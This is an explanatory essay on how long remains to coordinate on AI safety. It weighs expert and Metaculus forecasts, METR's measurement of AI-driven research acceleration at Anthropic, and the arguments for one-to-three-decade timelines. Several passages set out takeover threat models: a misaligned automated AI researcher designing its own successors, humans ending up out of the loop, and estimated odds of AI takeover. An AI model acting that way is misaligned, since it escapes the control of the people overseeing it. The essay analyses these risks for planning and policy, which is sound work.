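# How much time is left to coordinate on AI safety, and how to plan for a horizon of one to three decades

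## What a coordination window is and how forecasts of its length have moved

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A laboratory can do some of that work alone, but much of the rest requires several parties to act together. A developer that holds back a risky model achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one a month later, and a government that restricts dangerous training runs at home cannot restrict them abroad. The developers, governments and researchers who want joint action disagree about how long they have to arrange it, with estimates ranging from about a year to several decades.

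The *coordination window* is the time left in which an agreement or safety measure can still change the outcome. Its length depends on how fast AI advances and how fast people and institutions can act. A *timeline*, which in this field means a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone, covers only the first, so two experts with identical timelines will disagree about the window if one thinks a treaty takes two years and the other thinks ten.

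A horizon of one to three decades, roughly 2036 to 2056, keeps coming up in this debate. Some researchers offer it as a forecast. Others treat it as part of a probability distribution that starts next year and runs past the end of the century. Still others doubt that there will be that much time to coordinate by default, and want governments to gain it by slowing development.

### The arithmetic of slack

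No safety measure works on the day someone thinks of it. People have to recognise the danger, the parties have to agree on a response, somebody has to build the means of enforcement (inspectors, monitoring equipment, legal powers), and the arrangement then needs time to take effect. All of this has to finish before the *point of no return*, the moment after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Let N be the time from now to that point, and let R, A, B and E be the times needed to recognise, agree, build and take effect. Then:

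slack = N − (R + A + B + E)

Positive slack is how long the parties can wait before starting on a measure. When slack is zero, they must start today. When it is negative, the measure will come too late, and only measures with a shorter *lead time* (the time from decision to effect) are still worth trying.

A hypothetical example shows how early a window can close. Suppose the point of no return is twelve years away, at the end of 2038. If recognizing the problem takes three years, negotiating a treaty four, building an inspectorate three and phasing it in one, the process takes eleven years, which leaves one year of slack. The window for that treaty therefore closes at the end of 2027, more than a decade before the AI it concerns arrives.

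The sum is a little too pessimistic because the stages can overlap. Engineers can develop monitoring equipment while diplomats are still negotiating. The result also depends on the measure. Four companies might agree on a short pause within weeks, whereas an inspection treaty among rival states could take years, so there can be ample time for the pause but none to spare for the treaty. N can also change, since slower development delays the point of no return.

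Prevention and mitigation compete for the available time. *Prevention* means keeping a dangerous AI system or capability from being built or released. *Mitigation* means reducing the harm from a dangerous capability once it exists, through response, defence and resilience. Prevention has the tighter deadline because it must take effect before the capability appears, while mitigation can still help afterwards, up to the point of no return.

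### Time until what?

Arguments about how much time is left often go wrong because the speakers have different events in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of forecasts from November, separates six things that people may be timing:

- the development of an AI system with particular capabilities
- some impact in the physical world
- the point of no return
- the moment when AI has taken over AI research and humans are functionally out of the loop
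- a visible takeover, with AIs clearly in charge
- the death of every human being

Most published timelines concern the first item, and their dates depend on which capability is being forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) is AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with an SAR could still keep people in charge of the research instead of letting the SAR run the laboratory, though the research would go somewhat more slowly.

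The gap between two capabilities can be as uncertain as the date of either. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the central estimate for the time from a weak form of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) to the first superintelligence is 28 months, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 8 to 117 months. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, in Astral Codex Ten, uses a more demanding end point, an AI that could advance technology by a subjective century in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that this follows AGI within two years, 50 per cent within ten and 75 per cent within fifty. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is therefore compatible with a point of no return in 2031 or in the second half of the century.

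Visible economic impact is the milestone governments are best equipped to notice, but it may come too late to be a useful warning. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that an extraordinarily intelligent system inside a data centre might still be unable to transform the economy at once, much like a brilliant new graduate. Ord put the lag between superintelligence and senior-level competence at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If the long end of that range is right for most jobs, a finance ministry that waits for unemployment figures to change could still be in the recognition stage when the coordination window closes.

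The slack formula should use the point of no return, which is the hardest milestone to put a date on. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single moment of decision, but still finds it useful to speak of a point. Very few forecasts address it directly, so planners substitute the date of some capability. This is reasonable only if they remember that the real deadline could come before or after that date.

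### One distribution, several years

Forecasts can also appear to disagree only because each distribution has been summarised in one number. Ord gives an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using a forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading proponent of short timelines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's single most likely year (the *mode*) was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that the system would exist by then. The *median*, the date with half the probability on each side, was 2030. The *80 per cent interval*, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Such distributions have a long tail of later dates because AI cannot arrive before today but can always arrive later than expected.

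A campaigner and a civil servant could accept that curve in every detail and still sound like opponents. The campaigner might tell a newspaper that superhuman AI could be here in 2028, while the civil servant tells a minister that it will probably not be here by 2028 and that plans should run to 2050. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the public quarrel over timelines is like this, with one side stressing the early years because so much is at stake in them and the other reporting where most of the probability lies.

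The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) suffered from this confusion. It told a month-by-month story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and much of the press took the title for a firm prediction. The team later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

A distribution is also more useful than a single year for working out slack. If Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gave the date of the point of no return, a measure that needs one year would have had about a 90 per cent chance of being ready in time, one that needs four years about 50 per cent, and one that needs twenty-five years about 10 per cent. A project with zero slack at the median would still have had an even chance of being ready in time, which may well have justified starting it.

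### How "long" became short

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (April 2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. That was a bold position. A 2016 post that Toner cites took 8,500 words to defend a probability of just over 10 per cent by 2036.

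Advocates of early preparation already argued that work had to begin at once, because safety research, international consensus on which systems are too dangerous to build, and security against theft could take years or decades. People with "long timelines" answered that there was no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years, and that attention belonged on present harms such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible debate. With 30 years or more left, there was a lot of slack under almost any assumption about treaties, so waiting was defensible.

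That defence is much weaker now. In Ord's summary of the new usage, the short camp includes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said early in 2025 that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ord writes that many staunch defenders of long timelines now say human-level AI is 10 or 20 years away, and his example of a long timeline is Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. People who forecast human-level AI within ten to twenty years were once seen as alarmists but are now seen as sceptics, even though that is about as long as the old short camp thought the preparations might take.

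A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had become short only among the people Toner knows in technology. Two months earlier, the commenter wrote, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. The objection has some force, because the median forecast in the broadest current survey of experts is still more than twenty years away.

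### What the newest forecasts measure

That survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, conducted between 20 April and 11 May. Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by 2025 performance. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

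The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such a system will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80 per cent gives a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2039, and the same chance for 2039 to 2050, for 2050 to 2065, and for the rest of the century. The remaining 20 per cent is the chance of no AGI before 2100. Without assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median year is therefore in the late 2050s. This calculation is only approximate because the inputs are medians of many people's answers.

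The 2050 forecast is for when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, and the system must also be on sale at a tolerable price. A laboratory could have such a system in-house well before either condition is met, so the window could close before 2050 even if the forecast is right.

Metaculus users expect general AI about twenty years sooner. Their central date in the most recent 2026 figures is 8 November 2030, and the middle 50 per cent range runs from March 2028 to October 2036. An 80 per cent interval would be wider. Their tests for general AI also differ from LEAP's. According to the Longterm Wiki, a system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), show robotic skill, and score highly on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, and APPS, a set of programming problems. A purely digital system that ran all of AI research would fail the robotics test, so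 in that respect the bar is higher than LEAP's. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to hold down a job, which makes the bar lower than LEAP's in another respect.

The Metaculus date for the first general AI system has moved both later and earlier. An older reading of the question behind these figures, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030. The date was April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 by mid-March, and it has since returned to 2030. For a weaker form of general AI, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an estimate of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. That month passed without such a system, and the estimate is now September 2027. The long-run shift towards earlier dates is very large, but a change of two or three years within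 a few months is ordinary noise and does not justify redrawing a treaty schedule.

The founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI sooner still. Shane Legg distinguishes *minimal AGI*, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from *full AGI*, which covers the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports an interview in which Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He would count minimal AGI as reached once a system passes a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings have searched for months without finding a weak point.

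Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, after saying three to five earlier in the year, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what was known by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His forecast puts AGI of this kind in 2028 or 2029, several years before the 2031 to 2034 range given by counting Legg's spacing from 2028.

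Hassabis also argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". If a forecast of two to three years is right, following that advice would lengthen the recognition stage when there is hardly any time to spare.

### How far to trust the later dates

The LEAP experts have changed their minds slowly. In summer 2025 they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later, the average among those who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. AI capabilities moved faster. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation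 group METR put one model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

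This record is a good reason to move the LEAP median earlier, but it is not enough to determine how far. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right that GDP and employment would show no large effect by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted the year's results about equally well. Some of those with later dates expect the same test scores but doubt that the scores measure progress towards AI that can do everything people do. Reaching a benchmark three years earlier than forecast does not resolve that doubt.

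More argument among experts would not remove all the uncertainty about N either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the panel settled every dispute, anyone calculating slack would still have to work with a range.

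## The view that one or two years remain

Some forecasters think the time to coordinate will run out before anyone can settle these disputes. They expect AI to take over AI research during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and to build far more capable successors soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project holds this view most firmly. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this outcome is less likely, but still likely enough to justify a pause now. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

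All three were worried before November 2026. That month they gained a set of measurements from inside a leading company, which earlier arguments for short timelines had lacked.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to find out whether the company's AI was improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from the AI itself. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

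The main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains for its own models. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

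METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding all other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

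METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but that other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

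Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This matters at least as much as the 1.9 figure for the length of the window. If progress doubled in speed once and then held steady, an AI system ten years away at the old rate would arrive in five. It would arrive even sooner if the speed kept rising, as the forecasters who expect a decisive 2027 believe it will.

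A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that they posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The company's safety policy treats AI-driven progress as dramatic once capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" that standard.

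### A doubling means more than it seems to

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by a good deal more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much more. (Cotra is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.)

A model's capabilities depend on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally and only labour grows, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour,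 and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed today to perhaps ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about twelve times.

Cotra compares having ten times the labour to running a laboratory where every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times the staff would add less, because large teams duplicate work and wait for one another.

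Ten and twelve are close, but this only mildly supports the calculation. It weights labour and compute equally for convenience, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. METR (2026) had raised the second problem in May about Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a staff survey. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

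### From a speed-up to a date

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project issued new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues first separated the acceleration due to AI from the rest and got a factor of 1.7. Arithmetic gives about the same result, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. They then projected, in several ways, when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date of SAR |
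|---|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | Recent gains in AI's judgement about which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift, exponentially | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing research gain from each further point of capability | July or December 2027 |
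| Toy model of a feedback loop | Progress that feeds on itself through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered | Only those simulated histories that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line projection, the labour-uplift curve and the automation record all leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates are too late if automation keeps producing gains. The staff reports may exaggerate the present gain, which would shift the dates earlier. The full model includes further automation, which is one reason for its very early date. When the group also required the simulated histories to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because in many of the fastest histories the speed-up grew more steeply than it really did.

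After weighing all this, every contributor forecast that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will follow before 2028.

Christiano reached a similar view without the modelling. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers race without precautions that slow them down. Over three years in which the laboratories take no proactive steps, he put the risk near 50 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI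 takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that, besides METR's findings, Christiano cited the hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

Mowshowitz puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers pressed on and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted by expecting superintelligence in 2027.

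The step from SAR to TED-AI is the weakest part of the AI Futures Project's forecast. Tadepalli, who largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people are reading too much into them. METR studied the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI research may be automated soon, but doubt that an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field, since that may require data from medicine, management or engineering that no AI company has. METR's evidence doesn't address that doubt, so a person who held it in October has no reason to give it up. The evidence makes an early SAR more likely, but TED-AI before 2028 also depends on assumptions built into the AI Futures Project's model.

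Davidson, who created the toy model in the table, is more cautious than the group that used it. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks a doubling of the pace without extra compute rules out the claim that scarce compute for experiments makes more labour nearly useless. Compute could still become the limit a little later, which he had always found the more plausible version of the objection. He adds that AI progress would become two to three times faster even without an explosion, and thinks society could not handle that either.

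### A forecast that has moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates so often that critics can fairly ask how much weight to put on its newest one. The most likely year moved from 2027 in *AI 2027* to 2028 in Kokotajlo's forecast of early 2026. The group's forecasts at that time centred on an earlier milestone, the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was late 2029.

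In April 2026 the forecast date moved to the middle of 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons. METR had released a better version of its *time horizon* measure, which tracks how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a human. New models had kept to the fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Those changes were based on data, but Kokotajlo had also been impressed by one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

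In August the dates moved only slightly earlier. The group was by then dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added forecasts that extrapolate growth in company revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave even odds at the time of an SAR before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them thought an SAR was likely in 2027.

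Before METR's November findings, the group also graded *AI 2027* against events. It found that the quantities it could measure were advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, but most of that score came from benchmarks and data centre construction. AI's boost to research, which drives the scenario's plot, was only 17 per cent of what the group had predicted for that point. Revenue at the leading companies was about 80 per cent of the prediction and has since overtaken it. By November the group put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

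Frequent revision is not a fault in itself. The group promised regular updates in both directions and has kept that promise, which most forecasters don't do. All the dates fall within a few years of each other, so a government planning for the 2040s could ignore the changes, but they would matter to a company deciding whether to spend the next nine months on security.

A more serious worry is that the group's model did not predict METR's result. Even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The February 2027 median comes from the few simulated histories that match this result, so it depends on how the model behaves in cases its makers had thought very unlikely. They have looked for what went wrong with the model and say they could not reach strong conclusions. The five simpler projections avoid this problem,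 but most of them start from Anthropic's data or from METR's interpretation of it, so an error there would shift them together.

The result also depends on a small number of models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from publicly released models alone could reflect a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, with no change in the underlying rate. METR's data on unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no change in rate. But the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

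The choice makes a considerable difference. If the overall acceleration were 1.4, as in METR's analysis with all developers included, and 80 per cent of the excess were still due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. That is the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and a model filtered for 1.3 would be unlikely to produce a date in February. All these readings show some acceleration, but only some show more than was expected, and the forecasts moved because of that surprise.

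More data may not settle the matter quickly. Models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to see. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models and reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

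### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the index scores but not most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration, or for thinking that no bottleneck is in sight.

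The forecasts depend on these points. METR ruled out training compute as a cause of the faster progress by Anthropic's researchers, but Tadepalli suspects that they sped up partly because they had more compute for experiments. Davidson, by contrast, writes that growth in labour has accelerated and growth in compute has not. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less to the speed-up and is less able to keep accelerating its own development, because making chips takes longer than copying a program. The unredacted evidence might show which of them is right.

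METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR worked from records and interviews, and had not asked to try the unreleased models.

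Anthropic's own statements do not fit well with the suspicion that it gains from a report that makes its technology look powerful, especially with a stock market listing on the way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible, though it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. A company trying to impress investors would hardly have published the more modest wording. METR's criticism of the February report also makes it hard to see METR as a mouthpiece for Anthropic.

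There is fair evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence for the exact size and cause of the speedup. People outside the company can take METR's 80 per cent as a careful team's honest guess, but they should not use it in a model as if it were a measurement. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators read the full evidence without giving it to the company's competitors, and it would take far less time than writing a new law.

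### Planning for a window of about a year

If an SAR arrives in late 2027, measures that take several years can't be the first step. The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause frontier development or substantially *pace* it, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping. Ideally the whole industry would pause, giving governments time to negotiate an international agreement along the lines of the group's AI 2040 plan.

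The group gives two reasons for urgency. First, companies are not on course to *align* an SAR (make it reliably pursue the goals they intend), and a misaligned SAR would design its own successors. Second, China could probably steal the recipe for training an SAR, and perhaps the finished model too.

Theft is central to Christiano's argument. A company that decides in the middle of an intelligence explosion that its models have become too dangerous can stop safely only if nobody else can steal what it has and carry on. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" have recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Until developers have better security, he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms, since such ideas spread easily even without theft.

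He thinks the repairs would take months, possibly six to twelve. If the point of no return were twelve months away, that would leave between zero and six months to recognise the problem and agree on a response. A pause in algorithmic work would push back the deadline rather than speed up the repairs. Security would not solve everything. Christiano believes that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Developers mostly hope that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, when there would be little time to notice that the systems had failed.

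It is uncertain whether companies would agree to pause. Christiano says a pause is reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic supports it, but admits that few people share his view. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was measuring how much faster Anthropic had become at the time. An essay alone may well not persuade competitors to slow down.

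People can support urgent preparation without accepting the most alarming odds. In a debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, that society needs a plan either way, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. Even Erdil's 20 per cent chance of such an upheaval within about two years is far higher than the risks governments tolerate from other technologies.

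Mowshowitz argues that any such plan must not assume there is time left after 2027, and must not fail if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's own estimates give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI will not exist by the start of 2028, so even the people most convinced of the danger need a fallback. Securing the laboratories meets both conditions, since stolen models would be dangerous in any year. A pause that ends when developers reach stated standards of security and alignment can also meet them, because it does not depend on a date. A campaign that promises an explosion in 2027 fails the second condition. If no explosion comes, its organisers will have to tell the same ministers in 2028 that the danger is still close, and a delay of a year or two will look to those ministers like a false alarm, even though it is well within the forecasts.

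## The view that takeoff is one to three decades away

Many people who have seen the same evidence think takeoff is one to three decades away. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world become dramatic. These people expect 2028, and most of the 2030s, to pass without an intelligence explosion. Most of them think AI will last, but some doubt that companies can build chip plants, or that offices and hospitals can change, fast enough for an earlier takeoff. Others suspect that AI still needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

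### Why Erdil expected the 2040s

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home, and a chance of around 30 per cent that it happens within ten years.

People who expect human-level AI within a few years are usually extrapolating a trend, and Erdil begins by asking which one. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and extrapolating the share of American income that goes to workers would give a date a century or more away. Erdil prefers Nvidia's revenue because it reflects spending by nearly everyone who buys AI chips. Remote-capable jobs pay perhaps $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept multiplying at its long-run rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown roughly linearly,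 and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. The precedent is internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the following 25 years.

Erdil also doubted that a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, would break the trend. A researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, so AI should not master it much sooner than those. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and many algorithmic improvements only work at large scale. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and gave a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing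 power.

The last argument rests on *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that machines often struggle with what humans find easy and excel at what humans find hard. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the multi-step work AI agents did in early 2025. If the advantage keeps shrinking as the work gets more ordinary, automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. By Erdil's figures, all of Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024 had about one two-thousandth of the computing power of all human brains. Twenty years of falling chip prices and $10 trillion a year of spending would more than close that gap.

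Examples of the paradox are still easy to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right about half the time.

Erdil has since moved towards shorter timelines. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a median of 2040, about five years earlier than the essay's. Erdil also gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, compared with 10 per cent in ten years for a slightly different event in the essay. The revenue argument has held up worst, since sales at the leading AI companies have exceeded even those in the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's findings at Anthropic have also weakened the claim that more research labour would achieve little without more chips. The argument from Moravec's paradox has held up better against data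 from real workplaces.

### How long it takes to build more compute

Erdil expected growth to slow mainly because growth usually does. Bigger computing projects also take longer to finish, which Epoch AI gives as a physical reason to expect a slowdown.

| How a company gets more compute | Rough investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
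| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a cutting-edge chip plant from scratch | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a project's scale adds about a year to its lead time. Investors want to see what one round of spending has earned before they pay for a much larger one, so longer projects also delay the decision to start the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but including lead times moves the date to about 2035.

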